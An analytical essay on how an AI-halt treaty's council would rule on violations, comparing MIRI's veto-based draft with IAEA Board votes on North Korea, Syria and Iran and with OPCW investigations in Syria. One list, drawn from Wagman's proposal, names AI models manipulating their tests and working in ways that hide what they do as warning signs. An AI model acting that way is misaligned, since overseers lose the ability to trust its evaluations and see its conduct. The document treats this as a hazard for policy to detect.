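The dispute over vetoes dates back to the first attempt to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy and told the United Nations that no veto should protect a country that broke its promises. The Soviet Union, which could expect to lose most UN votes, refused to give up its veto. It also wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the plan failed. MIRI's November agreement avoids the Soviet objection by giving both rivals a veto, but this would let either one protect itself after breaking the agreement, which Baruch wanted to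 prevent.

### Could the accused stand aside?

The obvious fix is to exclude an accused member from the vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI took its dispute steps and the idea of inspections on demand, has a similar rule. When its Executive Council votes on whether to stop a challenge inspection, neither the state that requested the inspection nor the state to be inspected may take part.

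Excluding both sides from the decision works in a council of 41, where 39 members remain. In a council of two, excluding both sides leaves nobody to decide, and excluding only the accused leaves the accuser to decide alone. Enlarging the Council would not help while it decides by consensus, because each new member could also veto a decision.

A third decision-maker could break the tie, like the third arbitrator in the IAEA's model agreement. Another option is the World Trade Organization's rule that a dispute panel's report takes effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. If the MIRI draft had such a rule, a finding by the Technical Body would stand unless the United States and China both wanted to set it aside.

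The Technical Body would then effectively make the decision, and governments would instead compete over the choice of its Director-General, whose appointment needs consensus. Two governments that expected to accuse each other might never agree on a candidate. But they would be choosing before any particular accusation, when neither knew which of them would be accused, which would make it easier to agree on someone fair-minded.

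### The earlier version, with fifteen votes

The treaty on the book's website does not let a country veto decisions about itself. Like the OPCW, its International Superintelligence Agency has a conference of all members, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat.

| | Treaty published with the book | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected | The United States and China, with others possible later |
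| Approving an inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Finding a violation | Majority | Consensus, on the natural reading |
| Who receives compliance data | The agency, which informs all parties if it determines that a declared run broke the treaty | The Technical Body, which passes everything to the United States and China |
| Amending the main text | No party may object | Consensus of the Council |

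In the earlier version, each of the Council's fifteen members has one vote, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council have no veto. If all fifteen vote, eight can approve an inspection or find a violation, so an accused member would need at least seven others to withhold support. A boycott would be easier, because the Council needs two-thirds of its members, or ten, for a quorum. If the accused member and five others stayed away, the Council could not vote. The drafters could fix this by lowering the quorum for compliance cases.

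*If Anyone Builds It* also gives the case against a central agency. Governments would have to trust it with a great deal of authority, and some might suspect that its most powerful members controlled it. The notes mention an alternative, a narrow deal between the United States and China in which each would give up less autonomy. The November agreement takes that route by moving most of the checking from the central agency to the two powers, which already have intelligence services.

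The change makes the agreement easier to sign but findings harder to reach. It is unclear whether it was necessary. The United States and China both accepted compliance votes without a veto when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But neither depends on chemical weapons for its security or economic growth, and each may well think it depends on AI for both.

### Does separate verification solve the problem?

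Scher and colleagues address the worry that the Council would deadlock by having the United States and China each run their own verification. Under Article X, each country uses its intelligence services for this, and the Technical Body must give both governments, unfiltered, everything it receives or produces that bears on compliance. Scher and colleagues expect both governments would insist on their own analysis anyway, and they think two separate efforts would catch failures that one might miss.

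This would help a great deal at declared sites. Southland could block a ruling, but it could not keep Northland from seeing the chip registers, monitoring data and inspection reports that the Technical Body already had. Northland's inspectors would also be on site to approve medium-sized runs.

The guarantee is much weaker for an undeclared site, where the Technical Body has no meter readings or registers to share. An inspection could produce the missing data, but Southland can veto it. Northland would then have only its own satellites, intercepts and informants, which would put it in roughly the same position as the United States in the dispute over the 9M729 missile.

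Unfiltered sharing also gives the accused country the evidence against it. If Northland gave the Technical Body an intercepted message about Southland's data centre, the clause on sharing would send the message to Southland and reveal how Northland had obtained it. Another part of Article X commits the Technical Body to protecting state secrets and the identity of whistleblowers, but the article does not establish whether that duty or the duty to share prevails. This uncertainty might discourage an engineer in Southland from reporting a secret run. Northland's intelligence agencies would probably withhold their best evidence, which would deprive the Technical Body of the leads it needs.

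Other countries would see little of the evidence because they have no general right to the Technical Body's data. If Northland and Southland published opposite verdicts, the rest of the coalition would have to choose which of them to believe, and sanctions depend on third countries. In the book's version, the agency sends all parties enough information to judge for themselves whether there was a breach. That rule could be added to the November agreement without affecting either veto, but it covers only declared runs and would need to be widened to cover secret ones.

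Separate verification therefore protects each power from being fooled, but it does not produce a decision that others have reason to accept. A deadlock would leave Northland free to act on its own conclusion under Article XII. The drafters chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling, but they acknowledge that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires.

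### What critics have asked, and MIRI's replies

Critics have questioned why a superpower would give a body authority that it could not easily take back. MIRI's researchers have replied that leaders would compare being inside the agreement with being outside it. A member could run existing AI models on monitored chips, while a non-member would be denied chips and might see its AI projects disrupted.

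This is a good reason for a middle-sized country to join, but a weaker one for the United States and China, which would lead the coalition making the threat. For those two, the veto is probably a larger part of the attraction, because neither could be outvoted. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, but they expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. Leaders that frightened might also accept a stricter voting rule, in which case the self-veto would be an unnecessary concession.

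Another criticism concerns the agreement's restrictions on research into better AI methods. The agreement restricts this research because better methods would gradually weaken its compute thresholds. Training runs can be measured in FLOP, but no similar number separates permitted research from forbidden research. Technical staff would define what is forbidden and revise the definition, and either Council member could veto a revision. One reader described this as a committee that decides what counts as forbidden research. MIRI's researchers agreed that they did not yet have good answers on the details.

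Until they do, a member accused over its research could dispute whether the work fell inside the definition, and could then block the ruling even if it lost that argument. The notes to the earlier treaty state that its writers "are not well-versed in international law", a caution that applies to both versions.

### Proposals that put the decision elsewhere

Under some proposals, someone would judge a country's system of controls, so no one would have to prove a particular violation. Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or projects, against agreed standards of oversight. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling AI chips to those countries. The proposal is modelled on existing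 bodies, including the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that reviews countries' defences against money laundering and publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses.

Under certification, Southland would have to show that its regulators could detect and stop an illegal run. Missing chip logs would count against it even if no one proved what the chips had done. Each trading partner could act on the result through its own customs rules, without a Security Council vote.

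The scheme has two large weaknesses as a way of judging rivals. It covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a training run inside a defence ministry. And refusing a certificate to the United States or China would mean cutting off trade with one of the world's two largest economies, so the certifiers would be under great pressure to pass both.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A pause order would make compliance easier to judge, since investigators would only need to show that training had continued after it.

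It is harder to decide which institute would issue the order. If each one supervised the companies in its own country, Southland's civil servants would be judging a project that their own government might want to finish. If institutes supervised companies in each other's countries, a disagreement between the American and Chinese institutes would need a voting rule, and they would face the same problem as the MIRI Council at a more technical level. Institutes would probably handle ordinary cases better than diplomats, because their staff could argue about test results, but they would still answer to governments, which can replace their directors.

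*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's AI governance researchers, examines an earlier stage, in which states determine whether others are keeping various possible AI agreements. In that approach each government still judges its partners, as in the missile treaties, but has better tools for doing so. A council or a court could use the same tools. They would narrow disputes about what a group of chips had done, but would not settle whether a majority or a single government should make the final decision.

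The most recent proposal comes from Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who once chaired the Financial Action Task Force's risk group. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries should agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause in specified kinds of development. The signs could include:

- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
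- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- ways of working that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying becomes the rational choice. She also observes that Dario Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside the companies would solve the problem within a laboratory but not between rival states.

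Her pact would need a decision earlier than the MIRI agreement does, because someone would have to rule that a warning sign had appeared before anyone could accuse a country of failing to slow down. An increase in computing power can be measured, but how sophisticated a model's attempts at manipulation have become is a matter of judgement, and the company that built the model would hold most of the evidence. The country in the lead would have the most to lose from an early ruling and the best access to the evidence. If the United States and China each applied the list of warning signs for themselves, the likely dispute would be over whether the slowdown should already have begun.

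### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. Unlike the proposals above, it is a signed treaty, and its signatories include the United States and the United Kingdom. China did not take part in negotiating it. The convention requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

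The Council of Europe's AI convention relies mainly on domestic oversight. Article 26 requires each country to set up or name independent bodies to check compliance, with adequate powers and resources. Every party reports on its measures to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and regularly after that. The Conference can make recommendations about how to interpret and apply the convention. It has no inspectors of its own and relies on what governments and others choose to tell it.

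Under Article 29, countries in a dispute must seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, and the Conference can help them reach a friendly one. No article gives the Conference the power to find a party in breach, and a dispute can go to a court or an arbitrator only if both sides agree. An accused government therefore has at least as much protection as a member of MIRI's Council, without needing to cast a veto.

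The convention would also not cover most of the conduct that a limit on AI training is meant to prevent. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope. Research and development is generally exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If Southland had signed the convention and secretly trained a giant model, Northland would have trouble naming an article that Southland had broken.

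## How political were the IAEA's votes on Iran, Syria and North Korea?

The IAEA's Board of Governors has been judging governments since the early 1990s, so its votes show how a council behaves when it can find a member in breach. On North Korea, Syria and Iran, it acted on failures that inspectors had already reported. Politics had more effect on which failures the Board treated as noncompliance, and when.

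In most of these votes one or two of the Board's 35 members were absent or barred from voting.

| Date | Country | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1993 | North Korea | Finding and referral | 28 | 2 | 4 | China, Libya |
| 12 February 2003 | North Korea | Finding and referral | 31 | 0 | 2 | Nobody |
| 24 September 2005 | Iran | Finding | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela |
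| 4 February 2006 | Iran | Referral | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
| 9 June 2011 | Syria | Finding and referral | 17 | 6 | 11 | Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia, Venezuela |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran | Finding | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran | Demand for information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Niger, Russia |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran | Demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | China, Niger, Russia |
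| 9 September 2026 | Iran | Referral | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia |

### North Korea's plutonium

After its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, North Korea had to declare all its nuclear material. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors could test that story. Plutonium from a reactor contains an isotope that decays into americium at a known rate. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. Samples from the laboratory at Yongbyon pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium that North Korea handed over also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium left in the waste, although the two would have matched if they had come from the same batch. The inspectors concluded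 that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, but they could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

American satellite photographs showed two places near Yongbyon that looked like stores for the missing waste. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, asked for a special inspection, the IAEA's procedure for going beyond declared sites. North Korea refused, saying the places were military. The Board gave it a month, and within the month North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in noncompliance by 28 votes to 2 and referred the case to the Security Council. India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained.

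North Korea complained that the IAEA was acting on American intelligence. The United States, which was hostile to North Korea, did supply photographs, but inspectors used them only to decide where to look. They based their case that North Korea's declaration was false on samples they had taken themselves.

In December 2002 North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving the NPT. The board therefore needed no laboratory evidence for its finding of non-compliance in February. No member voted against the finding, and only Russia and Cuba abstained. China, which had opposed the 1993 finding, voted for this one.

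### The building in the Syrian desert

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. In April 2008 the United States gave the IAEA photographs and other intelligence indicating that it had been a reactor, built with North Korean help. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, criticised the Americans for holding the information back and the Israelis for bombing before inspectors could examine the site. By the time inspectors visited that June, Syria had cleared the rubble and put up another building.

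IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium at the Syrian site, and the original building's size and water supply suited a reactor. Syria said the building had been an ordinary military one and the uranium came from Israeli missiles. The inspectors thought the missile explanation was unlikely, but Syria did not let them return. In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

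The Board's vote in June was the most divided in the table, with only 17 of the 35 members supporting the finding. Russia argued that a destroyed site threatened nobody. By then President Bashar al-Assad was violently suppressing protests, and NATO was bombing Libya under a Security Council resolution that Russia and China had let through. Governments on both sides therefore had reasons for their votes unrelated to uranium. Russia and China kept the Security Council from acting.

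Fifteen years later, after Assad fell in late 2024, Syria's new authorities let the IAEA excavate the site. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said that the work "validates the long-standing evaluation" of a reactor built in secret, according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, cited the agency's confidential report that inspectors had also located about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it already made into fuel rods. The fuel had been made in Syria, at a plant that Assad's government had also hidden.

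The evidence against Syria included 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal, so it did not depend only on the word of the country's new rulers, who had an interest in blaming the old ones. The agency was still waiting for some sample results when the Board took up the case, as the Danish foreign ministry's *IAEA Board of Governors* shows. On 9 September 2026 the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in noncompliance (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). Russia and China, which in 2011 had voted against finding Syria in noncompliance, could have demanded a vote but let through a text that commended Syria for "resolving its non-compliance".

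The inspectors had not discovered the reactor themselves. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's basic safeguards system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A government whose intelligence service points inspectors to a hidden site may also vote on the result, so it is reasonable to suspect political motives even when the tip is correct. Inspectors looking for an undeclared training run would have the same weakness unless they had their own way to find data centres.

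### Iran's first case

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. ElBaradei reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for eighteen years, including uranium imports and experiments in enrichment and plutonium separation. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment. The Board deplored Iran's failures but did not call them noncompliance.

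In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the form used for enrichment. The following month the Board found Iran in noncompliance for failures reported in 2003. The evidence was 22 months old, and the main change since then was that the diplomatic deal had broken down. Twelve members, including Russia and China, abstained.

The Board delayed the referral for a little over four months, until Iran restarted enrichment research. Russia and China then voted for it. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and later imposed sanctions, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

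India supported both resolutions while the United States was negotiating a deal to sell it civilian nuclear technology. Before the referral, the American ambassador in Delhi warned publicly that Congress would drop the deal if India did not vote against Iran. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, said in 2007 that both Indian votes had been coerced. Neither resolution needed India's vote to pass, and the pressure had no bearing on whether ElBaradei's facts were right, but it made the majority a poor guide to what the members thought of the evidence.

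### The finding of June 2025

From 2019, inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. Russia and China opposed all five, and Burkina Faso also opposed the last. Support peaked at 30 votes in June 2022 and had dropped to 19 by November 2024.

Grossi sent the Board a comprehensive assessment on 31 May 2025. Its main conclusions appear in the resolution that followed, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025):

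- Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. These places had belonged to a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s.
- Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and had then moved items to places the agency could not identify.
- Some of the uranium from metal-making experiments at a declared laboratory between 1995 and 2000 was still missing from the accounts.
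- Iran had cleaned up locations and given inaccurate explanations, which the Board called "consistent with concealment efforts".

The agency could not determine whether the missing material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden. The Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities were noncompliance. Separately, it found that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, but it did not find that Iran had diverted uranium to a weapon. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

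Nineteen members voted for this resolution, three opposed it and eleven abstained. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

### Was it 2025 or 2026?

Arms Control Today dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) dates it to June 2025. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, also gives June 2025.

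The wording of the resolutions shows that the Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025. The operative paragraph of the 12 June 2025 resolution begins with "Finds". In its November 2025 resolution, the Board wrote that it had "found" noncompliance on 12 June. The corresponding paragraph from June 2026, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), begins with "Recalls".

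The date of the finding matters because it determines what Iran is accused of. The finding predates the Israeli and American bombing and concerns uranium that Iran had failed to explain for six years. A finding from 2026 would concern access to the bombed sites, and Iran could argue that access was impossible.

The Board did blur this distinction in June 2026. It recalled the finding and regretted Iran's "continued failure to remedy" the breach. It counted as part of that failure Iran's refusal to give access to declared uranium that the agency could no longer check, a problem that began with the war. In September the Board sent the Security Council both resolutions and Grossi's latest report, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), which describes the 2026 text as also containing a finding.

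The Security Council was no more likely to agree than the Board. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, though eleven members voted for it and two abstained (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

### South Korea and Egypt

Two cases that ended without a finding supply the best evidence for the charge of politicisation.

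In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA about experiments it had never declared. It was preparing its first declaration under an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Scientists at its atomic research institute had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and the government said they had done this without its knowledge. Other scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s, and the institute had also made about 150 kilograms of uranium metal.

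ElBaradei reported that South Korea's failures were a matter of serious concern. In November the Board's chair summed up the discussion in similar words. The chair also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. The Board did not vote, adopt a resolution or refer the case.

Egypt's case came up in early 2005. It had not reported about 67 kilograms of an imported uranium compound, and it had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium in its reactors between 1990 and 2003. ElBaradei, who is Egyptian, called the repeated failures a matter of concern, but the Board again made no finding.

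The Board had reasonable grounds for treating these countries more gently than Iran. South Korea's plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb, while Iran was building an industrial enrichment plant. Both governments also corrected their reports, whereas Iran kept changing its account.

These are good reasons for a mild response, but they don't show that South Korea and Egypt had complied. Libya had also cooperated, announcing in December 2003 that it was giving up a secret weapons programme. In March 2004 the Board still found it in noncompliance, but praised its cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. The Board could have done the same for South Korea eight months later. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's inspectors at the time, later argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that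 the Board should have done so for both South Korea and Egypt, and that its failure to act set a bad precedent.

South Korea and Egypt were both close partners of the United States. It is hard to prove that this decided the outcome, since the small quantities could also explain it. But the Board had no published rule for how much undeclared material, or how much concealment, amounted to noncompliance, so it could not show that it had treated friends and rivals alike. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by defining in advance which reporting failures automatically lead to a finding of noncompliance, and leaving the council to choose the response. Under such a rule, Southland's undeclared run would be a breach if it crossed the reporting threshold, regardless of the model's size.

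### The case that Iran, Russia and China make

China, Iran and Russia called the 2025 finding "politically motivated and far-fetched" in a joint statement on the day of the referral (*China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026, published by Iran's mission in Vienna). They said the finding had paved the way for the attacks on Iran's facilities and objected that the new draft did not mention those attacks. They also argued that the Security Council's old resolutions on Iran had expired for good in October 2025, so the IAEA had no basis for reporting on them.

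In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued that the evidence was too weak. He told the Board that a finding of breach requires credible and verifiable evidence, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material. He accused the sponsors of ignoring the Board's December 2015 decision to close its file on Iran's past weapons research.

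Russia's complaint was more about who controls the Board. In *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, Ulyanov (2026) said in June that the sponsors relied on "the numerical majority of Western states" and that Israel had used the 2025 resolution to justify its attack. He also said that inspectors had all the access they needed to Iran's declared facilities until the bombing began. Iran's mission dismissed the June result as a "shaky vote", according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against 'flawed' IAEA resolution*.

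In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that the IAEA's Statute legally obliges the Board to report noncompliance. They listed five meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which the Board had put off a report to give Iran time. They said the referral served "one narrow purpose", to meet that obligation, and did not rule out a negotiated settlement.

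### How well the two cases fit the inspectors' reports

The Board had found that Iran failed to cooperate over undeclared material, a failure the inspectors had documented at three named places. It had not accused Iran of diverting material. Najafi was right that inspectors had reported no diversion, but that did not rebut the finding. If noncompliance required proof of diversion, a government could escape a finding by hiding the material well enough. Days after the Israeli attack, Grossi said on television that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. His statement is consistent with the finding, though it undercuts anyone who cited the finding as evidence of a bomb programme.

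The Board's decision to close its file on Iran in 2015 does not help Iran's case much either. Some of the same secret programme was already known by then, but the particles at Turquzabad and Varamin were found later, and the Board limited its finding to Iran's conduct since 2019.

Ulyanov was right about access to the main stockpile. According to the IAEA report of 4 June 2026, inspectors had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. But the finding concerned undeclared facilities, and access to declared ones does not show what happened there. Iran had also kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and had stopped providing early design information about new plants.

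If Russia and China are right that the Security Council's old resolutions on Iran have expired, the Council no longer requires Iran to suspend enrichment. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, is a separate obligation and would still apply.

The Western governments' account is weaker on timing. They describe the referral as mandatory, but they drafted the June 2025 text that postponed it. Since the Board could put off the referral for fifteen months, the duty to refer does not explain why it acted in September 2026. It acted then because diplomacy had failed and Iran was refusing access. This may have been a sensible use of the Board's power, but it was a political judgement, much like the one in 2005.

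The claim that the finding caused the Israeli attack is harder to support. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said on the first day of the attack that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, seven months before the vote. Ulyanov's narrower claim, that the finding made the attack easier to defend in public, could still be true. Inspectors and council members can't prevent a government from using their work to justify an attack, but they can state plainly what they have not found.

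The complaint about numbers has some merit. Of the seventeen governments that sponsored the September referral, thirteen were European, North American or Australian, and the other four were Argentina, Chile, Peru and Japan. Since abstentions do not count, the thirteen could have outvoted the three opponents alone if all thirteen held seats and enough other members attended. Iran's foreign ministry also correctly noted that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support.

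A narrow vote is still a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The Syria finding had the least support, and excavation has since borne it out. Under the OPCW's two-thirds rule, the Syria finding and both findings on Iran would have failed, while the two on North Korea would have passed.

Russia's and China's votes suggest that alliances influenced opposition to resolutions against Iran as well as support for them. Both countries voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. From 2020 they opposed every resolution criticising Iran, although inspectors were again reporting undeclared material and changing explanations from Iran. By then, relations between Moscow and the West were much worse, and Iran later supplied Russia with drones for the war in Ukraine. The shift doesn't prove that the later votes were insincere.

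### Inspecting a site that someone has bombed

Iran's best argument that the votes were political comes from events after the finding. Attacks in June 2025 hit seven declared facilities that held nuclear material, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report. The agency halted its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff from Iran for safety reasons. It halted inspections again when the United States and Israel resumed attacks on 28 February 2026. American aircraft struck Iran in the early hours of the same day that the Board, at the request of the United States and its allies, demanded immediate access.

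Najafi told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible". He relied on two rules of treaty law that can excuse a state when unforeseen events make performance impossible or radically change the circumstances. Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, replied on behalf of the four Western governments that the agency saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away and could resume work at short notice. That reply covers radiation and collapsed tunnels, but not the risk of another air raid. The United States, one of Iran's accusers, could have given the most important assurance against that risk.

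Impossibility cannot excuse everything that Iran withheld, however:

- *Undamaged facilities.* Thirteen declared facilities had escaped the June 2025 attacks. By Ulyanov's account inspectors had returned to all the unaffected ones before the second round of strikes. Between then and June 2026 they got into only the Bushehr power station.
- *Written reports.* Iran's agreement requires it to report on the damaged facilities and the uranium in them, which it could do without admitting anyone. It had sent no such report.
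- *The fourth enrichment plant.* The agency did not know exactly where this plant was. It offered to examine the design documents at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, away from the site, and still did not see them.

Iran may fear that reporting where its uranium is would help an enemy choose targets for the next attack. It told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". This security concern is a more convincing reason for Iran's silence than physical impossibility. But Najafi's claim that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations is hard to reconcile with the law Iran's president signed in July 2025, which suspended cooperation with the agency.

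The Board's timing also lost the inspectors some of their access. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared facilities. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3 for its resolution demanding information, with Russia, China and Niger against, as JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025) reports. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. That was Iran's choice, and it had not yet let inspectors into the bombed sites under the agreement, but the resolution produced no better access than the procedures it helped to end.

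By September 2026 the agency could not say how much of the enriched uranium had survived or where all of it was. The attacks had destroyed much of what inspectors could measure and given Iran a plausible reason not to show them the rest. Syria's reactor raised the same difficulty, which was resolved only after a change of government.

The MIRI draft would allow a strike on a suspected data centre before any ruling. Such a strike could likewise destroy the chips and logs that would show whether a forbidden run had taken place, and the attacked country could then blame the attacker for every missing record.

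## Can technical fact-finding be kept apart from politics?

Technical fact-finding can only partly be kept apart from politics. Inspectors can protect a measurement so well that a hostile government has trouble disputing it. They have much less control over which questions governments let them answer, how soon they reach a site, and whether members of their own team disagree in public. In the Iran case, most of the dispute was about the Board's votes. After the chemical attacks in Syria, Russia and the Syrian government also tried to discredit the investigators.

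### A mission that could not name the attacker

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. In April 2014, after reports that helicopters had dropped chlorine on villages, the OPCW's Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission. Its job was to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but it had no authority to say who.

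That limit made it easier for Syria, the main suspect, to give the consent the mission needed to enter. But it also meant the mission could confirm a war crime without identifying who committed it, which left governments free to blame whomever they liked.

In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW. Once the OPCW's fact-finding mission had confirmed an attack, the mechanism could name the people, groups or governments responsible. By late 2016 it had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one mustard agent attack.

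Its most important case was Khan Shaykhun, a town where sarin killed more than 80 people on 4 April 2017. Sarin carries impurities from the chemicals used to make it, and the impurities in this sarin matched those in the OPCW's samples of an ingredient that Syria had surrendered for destruction. Neither team had visited the town, which was too dangerous, and Russia objected that nobody could prove where the samples had been before inspectors received them. The objection was reasonable for samples from rescue workers, but the Syrian government had also supplied samples, and those contained sarin too.

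On 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism blamed the Syrian government for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate, arguing that the Council should read the report first. Russia vetoed two more draft extensions in November, and the mechanism closed.

Governments that wanted attribution then took the question to the OPCW's Conference, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and the secretariat formed an Investigation and Identification Team. Russia argued that only the Security Council could grant such a power. The team's coordinator, in remarks published by the OPCW (2023), stressed that it is not a judicial body and cannot make "final findings of non-compliance", which are a matter for the member governments. Those governments used that authority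 in April 2021, when they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights after the team had blamed its air force for three attacks in 2017.

### The cylinders at Douma

An attack on 7 April 2018 killed 43 people in Douma, then a rebel-held town near Damascus, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*. Britain, France and the United States bombed Syrian targets a week later. The Fact-Finding Mission did not reach the town until 21 April, when the Syrian government already controlled it.

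Chlorine is harder to prove than sarin because it disperses quickly and the compounds it leaves behind can have other sources, so two gas cylinders were important evidence. One lay on a roof terrace over a hole in the concrete, above the rooms where most of the victims had died. The other lay on a bed in a different building. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

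Only the Syrian government and its Russian allies were flying over Douma, so if the cylinders had fallen from the sky, the government's side had dropped them. If someone had carried them upstairs, the attack was probably staged, as Russia and Syria alleged. The mission could hardly settle how the cylinders got there without also settling who was to blame, which its mandate did not allow.

Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had worked at the site, concluded that someone had probably placed both cylinders by hand. The mission's reports did not mention this possibility. After his assessment leaked in May 2019, the OPCW said it had left the document out because it pointed to who was to blame, and had passed it to the new attribution team. *Whistleblower versus watchdog* (2019), on the British journalist Brian Whitaker's website Al-Bab, recounts the exchange. The OPCW's explanation was weak because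 the final report relied on outside engineers who had studied whether a falling cylinder could have caused the damage.

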